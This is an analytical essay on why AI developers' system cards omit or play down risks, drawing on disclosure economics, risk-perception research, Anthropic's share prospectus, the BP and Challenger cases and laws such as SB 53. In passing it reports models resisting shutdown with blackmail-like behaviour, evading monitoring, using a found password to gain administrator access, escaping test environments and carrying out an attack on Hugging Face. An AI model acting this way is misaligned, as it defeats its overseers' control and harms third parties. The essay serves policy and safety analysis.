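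A study of two leaflets gives more direct evidence that a company's wording affects readers' estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe the 1980 study, in which the manufacturer of an oral contraceptive had written one leaflet for doctors and one for patients. People who read the doctors' leaflet put the overall death rate at 1 in 2,000, while those who read the patients' leaflet put it at 1 in 40,000. This seems to be because the patients' leaflet gave several actual death and illness rates, while readers of the doctors' leaflet imagined far higher ones. A developer that rates a risk as "low" without a number leaves readers to imagine one, and their guesses could be far too high or far too low.

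### From one person's judgement to a published document

Several people decide what goes into a system card. Researchers run the tests, others draft the text, and colleagues and executives review it. The published text might be unbiased even if everyone involved is biased, because reviewers can correct one another's mistakes.

Experts can be overconfident in their judgements. Slovic and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the right answer, but none of the ranges did. Experts also tend to be slow to detect gradual, cumulative effects. People knew that coal mining killed miners long before they discovered what acid rain from coal-fired power stations did to ecosystems.

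The closest historical parallel to a reviewed risk report is probably the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a multimillion-dollar assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study set ranges for the chance of a reactor core melting, using a procedure that had made individuals highly overconfident in experiments. Three years later, an outside review group praised the study's advances but was certain that it had understated its margins of error. A large organisation had published a report containing a bias seen in individuals, and outsiders had caught it. METR did something similar in 2026 when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey.

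Adding more reviewers may not help if they all share the same optimism. Suppose the true chance of a failure is 10 per cent. Each reviewer underestimates it by 4 points because of the shared optimism, and also makes a random error of typically 5 points in either direction. If 25 reviewers work independently and average their answers, the random error shrinks to about 1 point (5 divided by the square root of 25), but the average stays close to 6 per cent because the shared optimism doesn't cancel. The group is probably more confident in this average, even though it is still about 4 points too low. A company would do better to include a few reviewers who don't share the optimism, such as people who have never worked on the model.

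The rules of the review can matter as much as who takes part, because the same people could make a document more or less reassuring than its first draft under different rules. Suppose five reviewers read a draft, and each has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to an alarming sentence. If any one of them can have it cut, the sentence stays in 33 per cent of the time. If the draft instead omits a hazard, each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, and any one of them can insist on adding it, the hazard is added 67 per cent of the time.

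None of the experiments described here tested the people who write system cards, so any claim that an illusion of control distorts those cards is an extrapolation from students, gamblers and mechanics. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting safety staff from several developers and giving them test results for two models, one from their own company and one from a competitor, matched to be equally worrying. The staff would forecast how often each model would produce particular faults after release, including some that the developer could easily fix and some that it could not. Outside specialists with no stake in either model would make the same forecasts.

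The researchers would then compare the forecasts with what happened. OpenAI already uses part of this method when it makes forecasts from simulated conversations. If staff underestimated faults mainly in their own company's model, and mainly those they could fix, that would be good evidence of an illusion of control. If they were equally wrong about both models, the cause would more likely be poor evidence or general optimism about AI.

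Each participant would also write a one-page summary of the risks, so that researchers could check whether the bias carries over into written disclosures. Small groups would then edit the summaries into a final version, with some groups allowed only to delete and others also allowed to add. Researchers could compare the first drafts with the final texts to see whether the review removed the bias or made it worse. The study's main weakness is that it could only score faults that appear within months, so researchers would learn little about how well anyone judges a catastrophe or a slow change in society.

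## Legal, commercial and organisational reasons to say less

A developer's staff could have a good test for a hazard, judge the result accurately and still publish nothing, because the result might help someone sue the company, copy its methods or regulate it. Economists have argued, however, that silence shouldn't help a company, because readers will notice it and assume the worst.

### Why silence should not pay

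In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that sellers who can prove the quality of a product will do so even if it is mediocre. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the reasoning with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and students can choose whether to reveal theirs. If only those with 3.8 or more do so, an employer will assume that the others average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing their grades too. Once they do, the average of the remaining students falls to 2.45, and everyone above that gains by revealing theirs. This continues until only students with a 2.0 have no reason to reveal their grades.

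By the same reasoning, a developer with a mediocre result on toxic output would publish it so that readers didn't assume it was terrible. Developers would then cover every hazard that readers care about in their system cards, even if no law required it.

That hasn't happened, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for AI. The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that readers know the company has the information, that they notice when it is missing, and that whatever a company publishes is true.

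### How a cost changes the result

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that publishing is free. Suppose readers who saw a developer's results would rate its safety at v, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Publishing costs the developer c, measured on the same scale. Readers can't tell silent developers apart, so they rate each one at the average v for the group.

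Let T be the safety level at which a developer gains equally from publishing and from silence. The silent developers then range from 0 to T, and their average is T/2. A developer at T gets T − c if it publishes and T/2 if it doesn't, so:

T − c = T/2

T = 2c

Developers with v above 2c publish, and the rest stay silent.

| Cost of publishing (c) | Developers that stay silent | Safety that readers assume when a developer is silent |
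|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 0.02 | The worst 4% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | The worst 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | The worst 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | The worst 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

When the cost of publishing is 0.02, only the most dangerous developers stay silent, so silence is strong evidence of danger. It is much weaker evidence when the cost is 0.4, because even a developer with a safety of 0.7, well above average, would get 0.4 by staying silent and only 0.3 by publishing. A critic therefore can't infer from silence alone that a developer is hiding a serious danger.

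The model may also explain why an industry would be comfortable with none of its companies publishing. Publishing changes which developers readers trust, but the average rating stays at 0.5, so the companies as a group lose the cost of publishing and gain nothing. At a cost of 0.25, half of them publish and the average loss is 0.125 per company. Smith points out that firms in this position would prefer to commit themselves never to disclose, although disclosure may benefit society.

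Readers may also fail to notice that a hazard is missing, as most people did when researchers removed branches from a fault tree. Suppose that half of readers overlook the omission and give the developer the average rating of 0.5. With a publishing cost of only 0.02, the share of developers that stay silent then rises from 4 to 36 per cent. Inattentive readers could therefore protect a bad developer as much as a fairly large publishing cost would.

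These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) described disclosure research as a mixture of highly stylised models, each covering a small part of the subject, and found no central theory that unified them.

### Which hazards are expensive to write about

The model gives each company one safety score, but developers decide what to publish about each hazard separately, and the drawbacks of publishing differ between hazards. The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has measured these drawbacks.

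| Hazard | Main cost of publishing results | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Some embarrassing examples | Low |
| Prompt injection | Attackers could copy a working method, though not a failure rate | Low |
| Self-harm among users | Evidence for families who sue | High |
| Biological weapons | Misuse of detailed methods | Low for a rating, high for the details |
| Automated AI research | Help to competitors | Low for a rating, high for the evidence |
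| Energy use | Local opposition, new charges, clues about the size of models | Moderate |
| Job losses | Attention from legislators, alarm among customers' staff | High |
| Concentration of power | Attention from competition authorities | High |

Liability is highest when a particular person can show that a particular product caused the harm. A developer's own figures on how often its model mishandled conversations about suicide could help a lawyer suing the company. Anthropic evidently has a similar concern. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes its warning to shareholders that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

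However, liability poorly explains why developers say little about diffuse hazards. An accountant who lost a job to AI could rarely prove which company's model was responsible. Developers have more reason to fear legislators, who can tax or restrict a product without proving that it harmed any one person.

Trade secrecy is the strongest reason to withhold details about research and training. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) notes that detailed documentation can expose a company's advantages in training methods, data sources and model design. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The danger of misuse is highest for weapons tests, because a full account of what worked could help someone repeat it.

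Neither the need for secrecy nor the fear of misuse can justify leaving out a hazard completely. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can call AI security weaknesses a relevant risk without describing its defences. Similarly, a developer could name the concentration of power as a danger without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a criminal. A developer that doesn't mention a hazard at all more likely wants to avoid attention, as one employee suggested about the environment, or considers the subject outside the document's scope.

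Zhu notes in lecture slides on the 1983 paper that commercially sensitive information may become less sensitive with age, which lowers the threshold for publishing it. That could explain some late disclosures, such as fairness results that appear long after a model's release. By then the results matter less to competitors, but they also come too late for many of the customers who could have used them.

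### When readers can't tell whether a company looked

Ronald Dye (1985) showed that some companies can stay silent even if publishing is free. Suppose a company might have no result, perhaps because it never ran the test, and can't prove that it has none. If it publishes nothing, readers don't know whether it has no result or is hiding a bad one.

With safety again spread evenly from 0 to 1, companies that never looked have an average safety of 0.5. Informed companies that stay silent average T/2. Readers combine the two groups in proportion to their size:

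T = [p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p) × T]

Solving this for T gives √p/(1 + √p).

| Chance that a company has not looked (p) | Informed companies that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 1% | The worst 9% |
| 10% | The worst 24% |
| 50% | The worst 41% |
| 90% | The worst 49% |

Even a small chance that a developer has not measured a risk makes it much easier for the developer to withhold bad results without arousing suspicion. Readers know that a leading developer can easily test for toxic output, so they assume it almost certainly has, and silence looks suspicious. They have no reason to think that the same developer has measured how its models affect wages. If it has, and the results are bad, it can keep quiet and look no worse than a company that never checked.

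The AI agents without published safety results fit this model well. Some of their developers may have found serious faults and others may have tested nothing, and a customer can't tell them apart. Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem among large companies, where outsiders can't distinguish a firm that manages its AI risks well but says nothing from one that doesn't manage them.

In the model, a company does better by testing for harm than by staying ignorant, provided the test costs nothing and bad results stay private. When p is 50 per cent, a company that stays ignorant gets a rating of 0.41, while one that tests and publishes only if the result is good enough can expect 0.59. A company has a reason to remain ignorant only if the test is expensive or someone may later obtain the results, for example in a lawsuit. A court's power to demand internal documents could therefore discourage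 some of the research that would reveal a harm.

### Companies that gain from bad news

Both models predict that companies will publish good results and withhold the worst ones, so they do not easily explain why OpenAI put Astra's ability to evade monitoring on the first page of its system card. Smith cites research that found ordinary companies also volunteer more forecasts of bad news than these models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay.

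For some AI hazards, the cost of publishing may be negative. A Critical rating for cyberattacks warns the public, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is extremely good with software. If a warning brings in more business than it drives away, c falls below zero, and every developer in Verrecchia's model publishes. Emphasising safety can also bring in business. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by emphasising safety.

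A test of a model's biological capabilities shows both the model's scientific ability and the developer's responsible behaviour. A figure for lost jobs might also show what the model can do, but it would upset many of the people the developer wants as users. This difference may help explain why developers write at length about weapons and misaligned AI but not about inequality.

Commercial benefit is hard to separate from honest concern, because a worried developer and a boastful one would both publish the Critical rating. Admissions that don't advertise any ability are better evidence. Anthropic, for example, reported that it had left a gap in a model's safeguards for eleven months. The company may have disclosed this on principle or to protect a reputation for honesty, but it can't have been showing off the model. Talk of catastrophe may still serve companies' interests, but that doesn't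 explain this admission.

According to Smith, a company has reason to publish good news that is bad for its rivals, because it both impresses investors and discourages competition. These motives conflict when the news would help or encourage rivals. A high score for resisting jailbreaks makes other models look worse, whereas evidence of a faster way to do research could help other developers catch up.

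### Anthropic's share prospectus beside its system card

If these incentives matter, a company should disclose different hazards when the law makes it liable for omissions. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 allows a comparison, because the company first had to file a prospectus, the document that describes the business and its risks to investors. The US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if such a filing leaves out an important fact that it should have contained, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The public has no comparable right to sue when a developer leaves a hazard out of a system card.

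Adding a penalty d for silence to Verrecchia's model lowers the threshold for publishing from 2c to 2(c − d), where c is the cost of publishing. Every company publishes once the penalty is at least as large as that cost.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. The table lists the subjects journalists found in Anthropic's filing beside the page headings of its September system card.

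| Hazard | Prospectus | September system card |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Warns that models could do harm at scale and that measuring their alignment may become harder | 52 pages |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Warns of misuse and of harm to the business if safeguards fail | 30 pages |
| Concentration of power | Warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth | No heading |
| Job losses | Mentions them as a risk | No heading |
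| Energy, land and water for data centres | Warns of public opposition, new rules and charges | No heading |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Mentions overreliance once and loss of skills not at all | No heading |

The prospectus covers three diffuse hazards that have no heading in the card. On power, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the effects could "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". Anthropic had no better test for this hazard in October than in September, but it still wrote about it in the prospectus, so the lack of a test can't fully explain why the card omits it.

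The law is probably part of the explanation, but the two documents also have different purposes. A system card describes a particular model, while a prospectus describes a company and its surroundings, including the politics of the industry. Mentioning a hazard is also much easier than assessing it. The prospectus may cover more subjects, but the card gives far more evidence about any danger that appears in both.

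In the prospectus, Anthropic also treats harm to the public mainly as a possible cost to the company. It warns that AI progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, then adds that this could hurt its business. The law encourages this because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the end of civilisation would have much the same financial result for them as an ordinary bankruptcy.

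Insurance is a partial exception because it connects the company's losses to everyone else's. Nolan reports a warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, people harmed in one could go without compensation even if they won in court. The September card explains a lot about how Anthropic tries to prevent a catastrophe, but the prospectus raises the separate problem of who would pay for the damage.

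Chakravorti objects that the prospectus leaves out harms to other people. He gives examples of these omissions from a register of 103 AI risks that he helped create with the charity Oxfam, including a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. His point about scope is fair, but he doesn't attribute these harms to Anthropic's products, so its lawyers had little reason to include them in a document about Anthropic's shares.

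Anthropic has a formal duty to people other than shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. However, under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. An outsider who thinks the company neglected a public harm can't sue on that basis, so the duty gives the company little extra reason to disclose risks.

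### How much the warnings in a filing mean

Commentators disagree about how candid the prospectus is. Mills calls it unusually candid and notes that it discloses behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. The prospectus also describes how a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real system, collect more credentials and view someone's personal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine.

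The filing's warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks" is extreme by the standards of a prospectus, because almost no company warns investors that its industry could threaten humanity. But it is rather mild compared with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

Mowshowitz also describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate that companies include to protect themselves. If lawyers list every conceivable danger, a company risks little by mentioning one, and readers learn very little from it. Research on ordinary companies gives a more favourable picture of risk disclosures. In 2014 John Campbell and colleagues found that US companies facing greater risk disclosed more about it and gave more space to the type of risk they faced. Two years later, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi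 Hu and Hai Lu found that share prices reacted more strongly to risk disclosures with specific details.

These studies suggest that legal pressure can produce useful information as well as padding. They are less helpful on AI catastrophe, because the researchers could compare companies' warnings with ordinary measures of business risk, such as share price volatility, and no such record exists for a disaster that has never happened. Judged by specific detail, the account of the stolen password is more informative than several pages on threats to humanity.

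Environmental reporting is closer to system cards because companies have long chosen much of what they publish. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that some companies disclose instead of changing what they do. Critics accuse AI developers of a practice almost identical to selective disclosure, in which a company reports its relatively harmless environmental effects and omits the worse ones. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou examined selective disclosure in a 2016 study of 4,750 companies in 45 countries.

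Marquis and colleagues found that the most environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny. They argue that outsiders watch such companies closely and are more likely to notice selective disclosure. This fits the leading AI developers reasonably well. Journalists and researchers read their system cards within days of release, and the cards cover severe hazards at length. A little-known company that builds an agent on someone else's model can expect much less attention.

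Selective reporting is harder to prove for AI risks than for environmental damage, which makes it safer for developers. Researchers can put a rough price on a tonne of carbon or a litre of polluted water, and so work out whether a company has reported its most damaging effects, but they have no agreed way to compare a propaganda campaign with a small chance that a model escapes control.

### Omissions that nobody chose

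Some gaps in disclosures can arise without a legal or commercial motive. Mamirov and colleagues note that good documentation requires engineers, safety staff and communications staff to work together, although they have different priorities and often keep information in separate places. A result can stay on an internal page because nobody was responsible for adding it to the public report.

Their own figures give this some support. They used language models to search for public information about 50 AI models and scored how complete it was. The models lost 124 of a possible 200 points for missing information on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as facts. Hallucination is a familiar problem that developers can test for, and admitting to it reveals little. Developers therefore have little strategic reason to stay silent about it, and neglect is a better explanation for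 many of the gaps. However, the scores depend on what the search tools found and on the majority vote of three language models, which judged whether each subject was covered in detail, mentioned or absent.

A company can also publish accurate figures and misunderstand what they show. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. After an urgent recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, BP formed and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state.

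The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety (preventing accidents such as slips and falls) from process safety (preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP had concentrated on personal safety and significantly reduced injuries. Izundu quotes the panel as concluding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes problems that the injury rate didn't capture. Staff had allegedly ignored dangerously thin pipes and let equipment tests become overdue, and BP had not learned from near misses at any of its five US refineries.

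Injury rates appeal to managers because they change quickly enough for improvements to be rewarded. A refinery might cut its injuries from 40 a year to 20 while neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 to 2 per cent. Its chance of avoiding an explosion over five years would still be about 90 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent if maintenance had stayed the same. Its managers would therefore very likely see the safety record improve despite the higher risk of an explosion.

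AI developers could make the same mistake with scores that improve at every release. OpenAI has had real success against prompt injection, but that is weak evidence about whether Astra would sabotage a task unnoticed. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers resembles BP's overdue equipment tests even more closely, because both companies relied on a safeguard without checking that it still worked.

The analogy with BP has limits. Leading developers assess catastrophic hazards separately in their frameworks and risk reports, so they are less likely to treat a model's politeness as evidence that it is safe. BP's problem also lay mainly in what its managers paid attention to, which a longer public report wouldn't necessarily have changed. Finally, refinery staff knew how to measure the thickness of a pipe, whereas nobody can measure misalignment in AI as reliably. This makes developers' failures easier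 to excuse, although they are just as dangerous.

The Chemical Safety Board called on BP to use new indicators of safety performance. The nearest equivalents in AI would be near misses, such as a model that escapes a test environment or works around a restriction without causing serious harm. Some developers already publish such cases. A report that sorts events by the damage they caused would place an escape that harms nobody alongside an offensive answer that does little harm, even though the escape may be evidence of a much larger danger.

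### How warnings become normal

People who notice near misses may get used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After an early shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one, which the design was not supposed to allow. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, decided there was enough safety margin, and flights continued.

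More damage appeared on later flights, and each time they raised the amount they considered acceptable. The evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might not work in the unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them.

Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. In her account, the staff mostly followed NASA's procedures and recorded the damage in formal reviews, which made each decision look reasonable at the time. She did not think they were knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

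Normalisation would produce silence for a different reason from Verrecchia's. A company that fears lawsuits knowingly withholds bad news, whereas staff who have got used to a fault no longer think of it as news. The two warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack could be an example. But missing them doesn't show that standards had gradually changed, and the staff may just have misread something unfamiliar.

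Other evidence counts against normalisation. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI interrupted training when Astra approached a threshold. Companies that had grown used to danger would be more likely to leave the rating unchanged and continue training.

NASA started from a design in which hot gas should never damage the seals, so Vaughan could trace how far the engineers had moved from it. Nobody has a comparable specification for how often a safe AI model may deceive its users or ignore a restriction. A developer that tolerates one case in 100,000 this year and five in 100,000 next year may not be breaking any written rule. The thresholds in safety frameworks could serve as the fixed standard, provided that companies don't revise them whenever a model gets close.

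More disclosure wouldn't necessarily prevent normalisation, since NASA's staff documented the erosion and discussed it for years. A developer could likewise report in every system card that its model sometimes evades a safeguard, until staff and readers come to expect it. Reporting the rate the same way each time, next to a limit set before the first test, would at least make a gradual change visible.

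Internal documents could help distinguish deliberate silence from normalisation. If staff wrote to one another with much more alarm than the company showed in public, that would suggest the company was withholding information. If the internal discussion was just as calm, either staff had got used to the danger or the evidence was reassuring, and someone outside the company would have to examine the evidence to find out which. METR came close to such a comparison in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found weak evidence but no sign that Anthropic had hidden a result. However, this was only one section of one company's report, and Anthropic chose which documents METR could see.

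## Rules on what a disclosure must contain

Lawmakers can specify what a developer has to disclose more easily than they can change how its staff judge danger or how much they fear a lawsuit. California, New York and the European Union now have such disclosure rules for the most capable models. Nearly all the risks these rules cover are catastrophic, so developers must write about severe hazards but can leave out most diffuse ones.

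### The risks in current rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, which can be part of a system card (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws).

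The law defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
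- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude almost every diffuse harm. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, they would probably count as 1,000 incidents with one death each. Lost wages probably don't count as lost property, and nobody can trace a gradual concentration of power to one event. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include mass surveillance. Even some sudden disasters may not qualify. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals but supervised it at every step, their supervision would arguably count as human oversight and put the attack outside the definition.

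There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. California can fine companies for breaking SB 53, so they need to know what it covers, and other state laws deal with companion chatbots, privacy, fraud and workers. Politics also mattered, as the governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This makes compliance easier for companies, but New York's law also has the same omissions as California's.

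The EU's list is longer. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other systemic risks from their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists threats to societal well-being and democratic processes among the types they should consider. The Code therefore covers diffuse harms, but companies have much more say over whether to assess them. The resulting report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may learn little from it.

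The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which began with the G7 countries, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what organisations report. Saeri and colleagues describe how it has changed. In the first round, after the February 2025 launch, 24 organisations answered open-ended questions, and reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare easily. The May 2026 version has structured questions, with separate ones for model developers, application providers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). It covers AI agents and systemic risks, and invites companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But a company can still complete it without naming any risk that it faces.

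| Rule | Severe risks it covers | Diffuse harms it leaves out | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Three causes of a large, sudden catastrophe | Job losses, dependence, concentration of power and others with no single incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same three | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
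| EU Code | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Potentially any outside the four, if the company doesn't identify them | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Hiroshima, 2025 | No fixed list; open-ended questions | Any the company doesn't mention | None, because it is voluntary |
| Hiroshima, 2026 | Specific risk areas in the answer options, and systemic risks | Any the company doesn't mention | None, because it is voluntary |

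*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, is the source for the 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is the source for New York's 24-hour rule, and BCLP's *The EU’s general purpose AI code of practice* is the source for the European deadlines.

### How a legal list changes what companies write

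OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risk categories as the EU Code, including harmful manipulation, which the company's main framework leaves out. A legal list of risks can therefore correct a skew in which risks a company discloses. But the four categories do not include job losses or the concentration of power, and OpenAI did not add them.

Adding a risk category to a policy does not guarantee that system cards will cover it. In its new framework, OpenAI promised to place each model in one of three risk tiers for every category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such tiers in the cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was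 confident that it had complied.

Astra's card discusses misaligned AI at length, so OpenAI did address the risk of losing control of its models. But each tier requires particular safeguards, and without knowing the tier, outsiders can't check which ones the company had to apply. The dispute also shows that companies have an incentive to keep their promises vague, because they write their own rules and can then be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

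In November 2026 a Californian state agency recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would reduce companies' incentive to promise little. It would also make the choice of which risks to cover more important, because a mistake in the state's standard would affect every company at once.

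In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law's purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. California trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the claims. The state still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, and Ziosi and colleagues expect these decisions to shape how it manages AI risks for years. If developers have to produce evidence only about three routes to catastrophe, legislators will know far more about those than about emotional dependence, and their next law may well have the same gap.

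### Incidents that nobody had to report

In an early test of SB 53, California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's text makes this understandable, because three of its four types of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to an event that falls outside the definition.

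OpenAI disclosed its role anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That monitoring would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, which exposed nothing confidential.

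SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Such a summary could have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. But these summaries and incident reports are both exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed.

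Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, and publishing some details could help attackers. However, readers can't use a private report to judge whether a public one is balanced. Under all these rules, slow harms may also never trigger the reporting deadline, because there may be no particular day on which an incident occurs.

### A fixed list with a reason for every omission

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to list every control (a safeguard or management practice) and justify in writing why they included or excluded it. A disclosure rule could apply the same approach to risks, for example by requiring each developer to assess each of the 24 risks in the MIT list or explain why it did not.

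Such a rule would help with hazards that people overlook, because in the fault-tree experiments, mentioning a cause was enough to make people consider it. It would also make strategic silence harder. If a company had to state truthfully whether it had studied its effect on jobs, it could no longer hide a study by saying nothing.

Nobody has tested such a list on readers of system cards, so this evidence is indirect. A company could most easily game the list by writing "outside the scope of this document" beside every inconvenient risk. A regulator could accept only a few kinds of reason: the model can't cause the harm, another named document covers it, or the company hasn't looked into it. Readers learn a lot from the last reason, and it takes little effort to write.

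References to other documents would also help. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that no single report can give investors, governments and researchers the different information they need. They describe a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, which covered a domestic surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. If Anthropic's system card from the same month had referred readers to the threat report, they would have learned that the company had some evidence on a danger closely related to the concentration of power.

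Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on standard topics so that readers can compare the companies. Both have a stake in the idea, because Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

Whoever writes the list has considerable influence over which hazards look important, because a hazard looks larger when it is split into several entries. A company that wanted to emphasise toxic output could lobby for separate entries on insults, threats and obscenity. The list would also need a blank row for new dangers, or companies might stop looking for them once they had completed it.

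### Different lists for different companies

Because a supermarket and an AI developer don't need to report the same risks, Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers. All large companies would report on a small common core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each company would also report on the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those it is responsible for addressing because of its role in AI. A bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks because of its size, on fraud because of its sector, and on harm from interacting agents because of its role.

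The scheme mainly responds to commercial incentives, but its sector tier would counter them less than it might appear to. Saeri and colleagues define a sector's vulnerability by how much AI could harm that sector's own people, operations and assets. A developer whose model replaced a publisher's writers might therefore not have to discuss that threat, although the publisher would.

The role tier is therefore the important one for diffuse hazards, and companies seem unlikely to follow it without a rule. The Delphi panel rated deployers' responsibility for harm from interacting agents at 4.7 out of 5, higher than for any other risk, but only 1 per cent of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged that risk. By contrast, 67 per cent of companies in the sectors most vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged that risk, compared with 17 per cent in moderately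 vulnerable sectors.

A company could reduce what it has to disclose by choosing a convenient role. One that adapts another firm's model might call itself a deployer to avoid a developer's longer list of required disclosures. Its report could then leave out the concentration of power, because the panel gave deployers less responsibility for that risk than for any other. A regulator could prevent this by assigning roles according to what a company does and making companies with several roles report under all of them.

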